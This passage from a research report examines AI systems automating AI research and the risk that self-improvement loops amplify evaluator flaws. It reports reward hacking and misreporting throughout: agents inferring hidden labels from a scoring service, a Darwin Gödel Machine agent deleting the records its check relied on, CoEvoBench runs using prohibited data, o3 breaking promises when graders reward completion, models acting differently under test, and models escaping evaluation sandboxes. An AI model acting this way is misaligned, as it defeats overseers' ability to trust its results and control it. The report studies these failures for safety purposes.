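The AI Scientist did not improve itself. Sakana's researchers designed its second version, and neither version rewrote its own code or retrained the models it ran on.

Acceptance is also weak evidence of research ability. Generating papers is cheap, so a developer could submit many and announce only the successes, though Sakana reported all three of its results. Reviewers often disagree, too. NeurIPS, another leading conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

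### Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents

When a problem has a numerical score, no referees are needed to judge the results. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving Claude agents a problem of this kind, in which they had to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. This task stands in for the difficulty people will have in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

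The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. If the weak model's accuracy is *W*, and the strong model reaches *C* when trained on correct answers and *S* when trained with the new method, the score is

(S − W)/(C − W)

For example, if *W* is 60% and *C* is 80%, a score of 0.23 means the strong model reaches 64.6%, and a score of 0.97 means it reaches 79.4%.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a set of chat preferences, and the best method scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their code and findings, then reached 0.97 in five days. The copies worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

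The two researchers had less time than the agents. If they worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also adapting existing methods, while the agents started with the researchers' code and could try anything. The agents could check their answers against the test set as often as they liked, so their final score may be too high. Some agents found ways to cheat, for instance by changing one answer at a time and working out the correct label from the change in score.

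The winning method generalized beyond its original dataset to mathematics and coding problems. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues also ran a production-scale trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, using a method that had earlier scored 0.78. It added half a point, which could be chance. They suspect they did a poor job of extracting the necessary information from the larger model, and they didn't report a trial of the 0.97 method at that scale.

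People supplied research directions as well as the score. The agents improved much faster when each one started from a different, loosely worded direction. Without those directions, they soon settled on a few approaches. But in earlier development runs, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, testing and analysing did worse than agents that chose their own steps, which counts against rigid pipelines.

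Wen and colleagues question whether automated research needs good taste, since a variety of cheap attempts might replace it. An agent-hour cost about $22, so a company can afford to test ideas that an experienced researcher would reject, and the agents succeeded in several directions that their developers had expected to fail. This argument is good when a score can separate the successes from the failures, but the difficulty then becomes designing the score, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

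Agents are still weak at that kind of work. At OpenAI, they succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and evaluating models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. OpenAI's researchers also said they were still better than the agents at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing.

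### Choosing experiments more efficiently than experts

Research taste includes choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests only the last two, and separates them from coding skill by having the model under test describe each experiment in words. Another agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single GPU and reports back.

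The benchmark has eight tasks, including selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of GPU time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, at least two on each task. The best expert attempt on each task is the standard for comparison.

The main measure is how much less compute a model needs than the expert to reach the same score. A model that takes 20 GPU-hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2.

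| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | – |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, though the true figure could be only slightly above 1. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert. The efficiency multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

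The models' final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months relative to the experts' final scores, with no clear acceleration. Both trends can be right because scores rise quickly at first and then flatten. When the expert's last 20 hours bring only a small gain, a slightly better series of experiments can reach the same score in half the time.

The models were also worse than the experts at telling whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments. They have closed about half the gap in accuracy between repeating the previous score and making the best possible prediction. At the current pace, they would close 90% of it in October 2030.

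Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the submissions for new ideas. None contained a component missing from the research literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, and 92% of them only tuned or combined known methods. The tasks apparently reward skilled use of existing ideas, so they can't show whether people are better at inventing new ones.

### Two open questions and two rejected papers

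Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions that had no score. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to referee what it wrote. They call this a shadow evaluation. The answers weren't on the internet, and the referees had spent months on the same question.

One question was whether researchers can break a language model's "persona" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional GPU credits.

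The referees rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both referees complained of badly chosen data, poorly justified experiments and writing that was very hard to follow. In the paper on detectors, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could. The referee called this leap "highly non-scientific".

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU setups and ran hundreds of experiments, so engineering wasn't the problem. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The referees also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

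The agents gave up on those hypotheses too soon. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, mostly after small tests, and never changed direction in the 110 hours that remained before its original deadline. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Each agent could send its drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human referees later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The weaker models in *CoEvoBench* similarly failed to learn from their scores.

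Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked as accurate as the models. The result could still mean models are better at judging research than doing it. If so, a company could use their judgements to train models to do better research, and the limit might not last long.

Other AI reviewers were less reliable. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that the tool can't be trusted on its own.

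Kirgis and colleagues tried a simple form of self-improvement. After some pilot runs, they gave Claude Fable 5 the logs and asked it to fix the agents' harness. It made sweeping changes based on single runs, and none of the changes seemed to address the main problems.

A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness had similar faults, except that this agent spent its $3,000 too fast, running out in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. But it found real data for its tests, whereas Opus had relied mostly on artificial examples.

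Two questions are a very small sample. The referees knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The core team also disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These biases might have lowered the papers' scores by a point or so, but the AI reviewer found many of the same faults. The requirement to submit a paper may have hurt the papers more, because an agent that had found nothing couldn't report that.

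### Inventing a method and doing a research organisation's work

Some problems have a clear measure of success but seem to need a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a training technique as good as one that people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper that introduced it. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, their best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

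This was a demanding standard because it used a single successful invention as the comparison. The researchers who found it may have failed many times first, and most researchers given the same task might also have fallen well short. Still, the result suggests that a clear measure isn't always enough.

Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. It graded the output by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

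The models were better at clearly defined tasks than at ones that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An experienced researcher would probably have checked the setup first.

Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that would have to judge its own results.

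### How much the design of the task explains

Differences between models can't explain why these results conflict. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, did nearly as well as the best experts on *TasteVal*. Opus 4.6, an older model, far outscored Anthropic's two researchers on the weak-to-strong problem. The agents did well when they could measure their progress, but poorly when they had to decide what evidence would answer the question.

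Feedback matters partly because it corrects bad judgement. On a scored task, an agent that gives up on a good idea too early can see its score stall and try again, but in a shadow evaluation it gets no signal so clear. Anthropic's comparison of next steps, in which another Claude chose between proposals by people and models, is an intermediate case because people had already chosen the problem.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of feedback by hiding the scoring rule and the validation data on four of their tasks. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks. The comparison also disadvantages the models, because the experts could see their scores.

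If hiding the score halves a model's efficiency, that explains some of the gap but probably not two clear rejections. The shadow evaluations also required an original contribution and a readable paper, which *TasteVal* did not. *TasteVal* also combines short experiments with reliable scores, which is unusual in research on the largest models.

A score for good research questions would be hard to build because experts disagree about which questions are good. Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals for its TASTE benchmark, and at first they agreed only slightly more often than chance. Discussion and the removal of less confident judgements left 92 comparisons, and Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with these 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60% at its highest reasoning setting. But agreement with experts may be the wrong target,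 since the weak-to-strong agents succeeded with ideas that experts had expected to fail.

### What newer models change

The evidence so far suggests that newer language models are improving on tasks without visible scores as well as on scored ones, which doesn't fit well with the idea that choosing questions and judging results are beyond them. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test with hidden scores, Opus 5.0 was more than nine times as efficient as Opus 4.5, about the same improvement as with visible scores. If efficiency doubles every three months, a model that loses half its efficiency is set back by only about three months. The test covered four tasks and two models, so the result is only suggestive.

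Newer models also make better use of their time. In *TasteVal*, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs improved on their best result in the last 10 of their 40 GPU-hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Models failed every task in a smaller trial at Epoch in February 2026. By October, they made basic charts so well that Epoch removed that task from the test and partly automated it. If the October and November rounds are comparable, Fable gained 17 points between versions 5.1 and 5.2, while Astra gained none.

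No comparable series exists for choosing research questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, on a larger set of papers. If those papers still fail for the same reasons, the case for a lasting limit will be much stronger. For now, that case depends mainly on results from Opus 4.8, which is several releases old, and on one attempt to reinvent one method.

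Even a small remaining human role could greatly affect compounding. Jaffe and Sherburn added their trend to Cunningham and colleagues' model of self-sustaining progress. The multiplier doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point makes experiments about 15% more productive. If AI directed every experiment and companies spent nothing on human researchers, progress would be self-sustaining across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of better researchers.

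If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would be self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. If Ho and Whitfill are right that compute takes two thirds of spending today, people get roughly the remaining third. Jaffe and Sherburn call the calculation a naive extrapolation. It assumes that their small, clearly scored tasks show how fast judgement is improving in research on the largest models.

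## How likely runaway evaluator errors are

A self-improvement loop keeps whatever its evaluator scores highly, so a mistake in the evaluator can become part of the system. It becomes a runaway error if the loop exploits the mistake, passes the exploit on to later versions and enlarges it over further rounds. This takes five steps:

1. The evaluator has a flaw.
2. The loop produces a change that exploits the flaw.
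3. The loop keeps the change.
4. Later versions inherit the exploit and enlarge it.
5. No outside check stops them.

The first three steps are common. The evidence on the fourth is mixed, and none of the loops described so far is known to have gone through all five.

A runaway error requires all five steps, so their chances multiply. If each step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, about 3% of loops would produce a runaway error. If the first three steps were certain and the other two stayed at 50%, 25% of loops would. Where flaws and exploits are common, safety depends mostly on whether the exploits grow and whether anyone outside the loop notices them.

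### How often loops exploit flaws

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. A well-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, Sakana AI's system for writing faster GPU kernels, announced in February 2025. Outside users couldn't reproduce some of its very large speedups because the system had found a weakness in the test code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana acknowledged the problem and began making the tests harder to exploit. Recursive also hardened the evaluators for its own research system, but hardening removes known flaws without showing how many are left.

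*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a loop quickly found such a flaw. The underlying model's output sometimes included made-up results for tests it had not run. The developers asked the system to fix this, and an automatic check gave each new agent a score of up to 2. During 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by honest means, such as deleting made-up results from the model's output. Another scored a perfect 2 without solving the problem, after only two changes in its line of descent. It had removed the records that the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone.

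The cheating agent therefore scored higher than the best agent that didn't cheat. The Darwin Gödel Machine is more likely to pick high-scoring agents for further development, so its rules favoured the cheating agent. The agents couldn't see the code of the check in this case. Cheating was more frequent when they could, though the developers give no figures.

Limiting how often agents can consult the evaluator seems to help less. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, some agents worked out correct answers by probing the scoring service, and unlimited submissions made this cheating worse. But a cap stopped it only when agents were limited to about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical cap, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and the same exploits appeared.

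In *CoEvoBench*, frontier models had 24 hours to improve a weaker agent. Xiao and colleagues used an AI agent to search the complete record of each run for rule-breaking, then reviewed everything it flagged. They confirmed violations in 22 of 75 runs (29%).

| Improving model | Runs with violations, out of 15 | Average score | Score if those runs count as no improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 7.9% | 5.5% |
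| Qwen3.8-max | 6 | 9.4% | 7.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 24.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 31.2% | 31.2% |

All 22 runs accessed prohibited data, and six also trained on it. None of the final harnesses contained test answers or code written for particular test tasks, so some of the violations may have brought no benefit. But the audit counted only confirmed violations, so the true number could be higher. The two strongest models broke the rules least, which is evidence against the view that better optimisers always cheat more.

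However, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a September 2026 review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the typical exploit now involves more steps, and more complex ones. In one study it cites, models explained what they were doing in their written reasoning in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Reading this reasoning could therefore catch many exploits, but a reader might miss some that look like ordinary work.

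### How luck can look like progress

Random errors in an evaluator can mislead a loop even if nothing exploits them. Suppose 100 candidates are equally good, but chance moves each score up or down. On average, the top scorer will appear about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is, where the standard deviation is the typical size of the random error. The figure is 1.5 with ten candidates and 3.2 with 1,000.

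The main AIDE² run graded up to 100 agents. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 in the grade as small compared with the variation between runs, so a standard deviation of 0.01 is plausible. The best of 100 equally good agents would then appear 0.025 better than average by luck, which is a third of the rise in the main run. Luck can't explain the whole rise, because the evolved agents also did better on new tasks.

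A lucky score matters more in a loop than in a single experiment, because the winning candidate becomes the starting point for later work. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one false acceptance can send the rest of the search in the wrong direction. A false acceptance also raises the score that later candidates have to beat, so the loop may reject real improvements.

Luck alone doesn't cause runaway errors. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 increases the expected overestimate of the winner's score by only about 0.7 standard deviations, and testing the winner on new tasks usually exposes it. Exploiting a flaw in the evaluator is more dangerous because it produces a high score every time the same evaluator runs, so repeating the test would make people more confident in a wrong result.

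Luck and overfitting can be hard to tell apart. In one *CoEvoBench* run, Astra's final agent solved 42 of the 51 app tasks used for selection, but only 22 of the 51 test tasks. If its true success rate was 43% and the tasks were independent, chance would typically move its score by about 3.5 tasks. The best of 16 equally good candidates, the most that any run produced, would score about six tasks too high by luck. The actual gap was 20 tasks. Luck could account for more than six, because many of the tasks are variants of one another. But the test tasks may also have been harder, or Astra may have fitted its agent too closely to the selection tasks, though it saw only the scores on them and never their contents.

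### Whether later versions inherit errors

An exploit that passes to later versions without growing is an ordinary bug, though it can be hard to remove. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that when self-modifying coding agents learned bad habits from a faulty benchmark, those habits often persisted after further evolution on clean benchmarks.

In AIDE², reward hacking became less common as the loop went on. Srikanth and colleagues tested this with GPU kernels, which were not among the selection tasks. After the agents had written kernels seeing only how fast each one ran in isolation, Srikanth and colleagues put the kernels into programs that train three kinds of model. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it had appeared more than 2% faster in isolation but then crashed or lost over half of that speedup in training.

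The initial agent did this in 55% of 38 cases, the agent from step 47 in 39%, and the final agent in 32%. The agent that Weco's engineers built also did it in 39%. The rate showed no sign of growth, though the exact size of the fall from 55% to 32% is uncertain because it amounts to about nine cases and some of the 38 probably share a kernel.

The test measures how the speedup changed, but not what the agent intended. A kernel can look fast in isolation but run slowly in training because the agent tested it too narrowly, so more careful engineering may explain part of the fall. The final agent's prompts also contain a fixed reminder that hidden data will decide the score and that solutions should generalise. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which of the accepted rewrites caused the fall.

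The final agent also repaired the faulty scoring script instead of exploiting it. But the repair shows that code written by the loop could change how the hidden score was calculated. The loop selects changes that raise the grade, so it could also have kept a change that corrupted the script in the agent's favour.

### Growing attention to the grader in model training

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found a trend in the opposite direction in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The study examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run, which included no safety training. It tested whether the model followed its developers' wishes or its beliefs about what the grader rewarded,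 which usually lead to the same behaviour.

To separate them, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
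|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. On average across 14 evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

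These results come from one training run, and the trend was stronger on some evaluations than others. The invented documents also made the earlier version keep its promise more often, regardless of their claims about the grader, so the exact growth in the gap is uncertain. A model that follows its grader does no harm while the grader is right, but it could also follow the grader's mistakes.

Højmark and colleagues also found a way a small error could grow. They compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a copy trained to cheat on tests. On average, the original shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points, and the copy by 86. Learning to exploit some tests had apparently made the model more attentive to graders in general.

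### How an exploit spreads, and where it levels off

A behaviour can spread in training even if nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which the change in a trait's average level depends on how strongly the trait correlates with success. In a small simulation where training rewarded only the quality of an action, a second trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and rarer when it tended to accompany poor ones. The trait couldn't spread if no action showed it to begin with.

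*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast training strengthens a behaviour. If a share π of attempts shows the behaviour, and those attempts score Ā above the average, each batch of training strengthens it in proportion to π × Ā. As the behaviour becomes common, it raises the average, so its advantage shrinks. If the reward gap between attempts with and without the behaviour is fixed, the rate is proportional to π(1 − π). A behaviour found in 1% of attempts therefore spreads about 25 times more slowly than one found in half of them.

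A related formula, with one constant fitted to a single training run, predicted how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. The same approach accurately predicted how changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour.

On this account, an exploit spreads slowly at first, then rapidly, and levels off once nearly every attempt uses it. The rapid phase could look like a runaway, but a true runaway would need new exploits to keep appearing as the old ones level off, much as compounding across an AI company needs new loops when single loops stop producing gains. The best time to act is during the slow start, although an exploit that appears in one attempt in a hundred is easy to miss.

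A general habit of pleasing the grader doesn't depend on finding new exploits, because it is rewarded on almost every task. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training with the same compute will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Adding more kinds of task, the obvious remedy, makes any one exploit less useful, but it may strengthen the habit of looking for what the grader rewards.

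### Why AIDE² and o3 moved in opposite directions

Hidden scores may explain part of the difference. AIDE² graded its agents on private data, so an agent that exploited the public score it saw while working gained nothing and wasted part of its budget. Selection therefore worked against exploits. Selecting by the public score could have kept many of the rewrites that AIDE² rejected.

The o3 run had no second score of this kind. The grader's score was the reward, so training strengthened any behaviour that scored well, including behaviour the grader's designers didn't intend. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers saw more cheating when agents could read the check, which fits this explanation. But their cheating agent got its perfect score while the check was hidden, so hiding the check isn't enough to prevent cheating if an agent can change the records the check uses.

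The systems also differ in that AIDE² made a few changes to a harness, whereas reinforcement learning repeatedly changes a model's weights. One study measured whether a speedup survived in real use, and another measured how far beliefs about a grader changed a model's behaviour. A better test would be to run AIDE² again from the same starting agent, select rewrites by the public score and see whether reward hacking rose.

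### Improving the evaluator along with the agent

A loop has as long as it needs to find the flaws in a fixed evaluator, and the evaluator stops being useful when agents get close to the maximum score. University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) argues that evaluation should improve automatically to keep up with the system it measures. But the evaluator and the agent could then drift in the same wrong direction.

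Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, try to prevent this by dividing a run into periods. Within each period, a single fixed AI evaluator scores every agent. Meanwhile, the system develops other evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that people have accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, a new evaluator replaces the current one only if it does better on those examples. The system then discards all scores that depended on the old evaluator.

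The fixed examples limit how far the evaluator can drift. Suppose each evaluator's measured accuracy is within two percentage points of its true accuracy on the examples. A replacement can then be at most four points worse than the evaluator it replaces. If the recorded scores are kept unchanged and each new evaluator must beat the best one, the evaluator after ten replacements is still at most four points worse than the original. If each replacement were instead chosen by a new comparison that ignored earlier scores, with the same error every time, ten replacements could lower accuracy by up to 40 points.

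However, this protects only against mistakes that the examples can reveal. Iacob and colleagues found that a reviewer developed by an earlier method, which did not replace evaluators, accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The human papers used as examples couldn't expose this bias, and a loop that trained writers to get papers accepted by such a reviewer would have exploited it.

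To correct the bias, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 29% to 31% of papers by the system's improved writers and 32% of papers by people. But half of the human papers had actually been accepted, so the new reviewer was too harsh on them. Its accuracy was 80%, lower than the lenient reviewer's. The method also assumes that the AI-written papers deserved rejection, which nobody checked.

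The improved writers did better on average with a panel of four AI reviewers, which accepted 40.5% of the best writer's papers, compared with 21.8% for a writer from the earlier method. But one reviewer accepted 5% of the best writer's papers while another accepted 86%. Without human referees, we can't tell how much the papers improved.

The evidence is better on software tasks, where tests check the result. The agent developed with a changing code reviewer passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for one developed with fixed evaluation. An evolving evaluator can therefore be useful when something more reliable checks it. *VeriEvolve* (2026) notes that other systems with improving evaluators still check them against an outside benchmark, a formal verifier, known answers or human judgement. *VeriEvolve* also uses an outside check.

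### Checks from outside the loop

Outside checks have caught several of these exploits. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a record of every change, so its developers could trace how an agent had reached a perfect score. Outside users found the AI CUDA Engineer's false speedups, and an audit found the violations in *CoEvoBench*. But these are only the exploits that somebody caught, so they don't show how many go unnoticed.

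Some results have also passed an outside check. In another Anthropic experiment, AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy. Their best method also made the model safer in a separate audit that used multi-turn conversations, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. This is good evidence that the agents hadn't merely learned to satisfy the original benchmarks.

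A model that pays attention to graders could weaken such checks. Højmark and colleagues point out that it may adjust its behaviour to pass a safety test, then behave differently when nobody is grading it. They give examples of models recognising that the experiment they were in was a test. A model's written reasoning may not reveal the problem. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, early and late versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of attempts, although the later version was much more sensitive to what it believed graders rewarded. During Claude Opus 4.8's training, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

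A check also has to be out of the system's reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 several of the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them during internal evaluations and compromised parts of its research infrastructure. A hidden test protects a loop only if the agents lack permission to read or change it and that restriction works. AIDE²'s repaired script is a much milder example of the same problem.

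People remain the final check at AI companies. At OpenAI, they decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. But thorough checking takes a lot of time and work, so a company that wants faster rounds has an incentive to check less.

### What a run of clean results can rule out

A few runs without a runaway error reveal little about how often one would occur. If each run has a chance *p* of failure, the chance that *n* independent runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

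p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large *n*, this is close to 3/n.

| Clean runs | Failure rate could still be as high as | Estimate from 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 15 | 18% | 20% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Ten clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of one in four. Astra's 15 runs without a confirmed violation in *CoEvoBench* are compatible with a violation rate of up to 18%. AIDE² had only three complete runs, so even if all three were clean, they would rule out very little. The 99 rewrites in its main run are not 99 independent trials, because they share a history and an evaluator.

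The calculation also assumes that every failure is detected. If an audit catches only half of them, ten apparently clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 52%. The runs must also be comparable to those being predicted. Clean results from short runs with an older model don't firmly limit how often a stronger model might fail over hundreds of rounds.

Even a low rate of runaway errors can matter when loops are common. A company that ran 1,000 loops a year, each with a 0.3% chance of failure, would expect about three failures a year. The published experiments are far too few to show that runaway errors are rare, though the statistics don't show that they are likely either.

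### How compounding changes the risk

Weak compounding gives people more time to catch mistakes. AIDE² took eight days to accept seven rewrites, so a person could have read each one before the loop built on it. A future system working 100 times as fast would accept seven rewrites in about two hours. Shrinking gains also give people less reason to let a loop run for long without inspection.

An evaluator error can do harm even without compounding. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced an agent that defeated its check after only two changes. If a company used a faulty test to approve thousands of code changes, it could approve the same mistake many times, even if the agent writing the code never improved. Slow progress protects people only if they use the extra time to look for errors.

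Better optimisers also tend to be better at finding flaws in the evaluator. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with its standard harness. Yet Astra, a newer model, had no confirmed violations in *CoEvoBench*, and reward hacking fell as AIDE²'s agents improved. Training can make a model better at finding flaws but less willing to exploit them. If self-improvement compounded, each generation would be better at finding flaws, so the evaluator and the outside checks would have to improve at least as fast.

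The risk therefore probably varies a lot with the kind of loop. Runaway errors seem unlikely in a short harness-improvement run with fixed weights, well-protected hidden scores and people who inspect the accepted changes. Large-scale reinforcement learning is more worrying, because it makes far more updates than anyone can inspect and strengthens whatever behavior the grader rewards. In the o3 run, attention to the grader increased even though no improved model was in charge of training.
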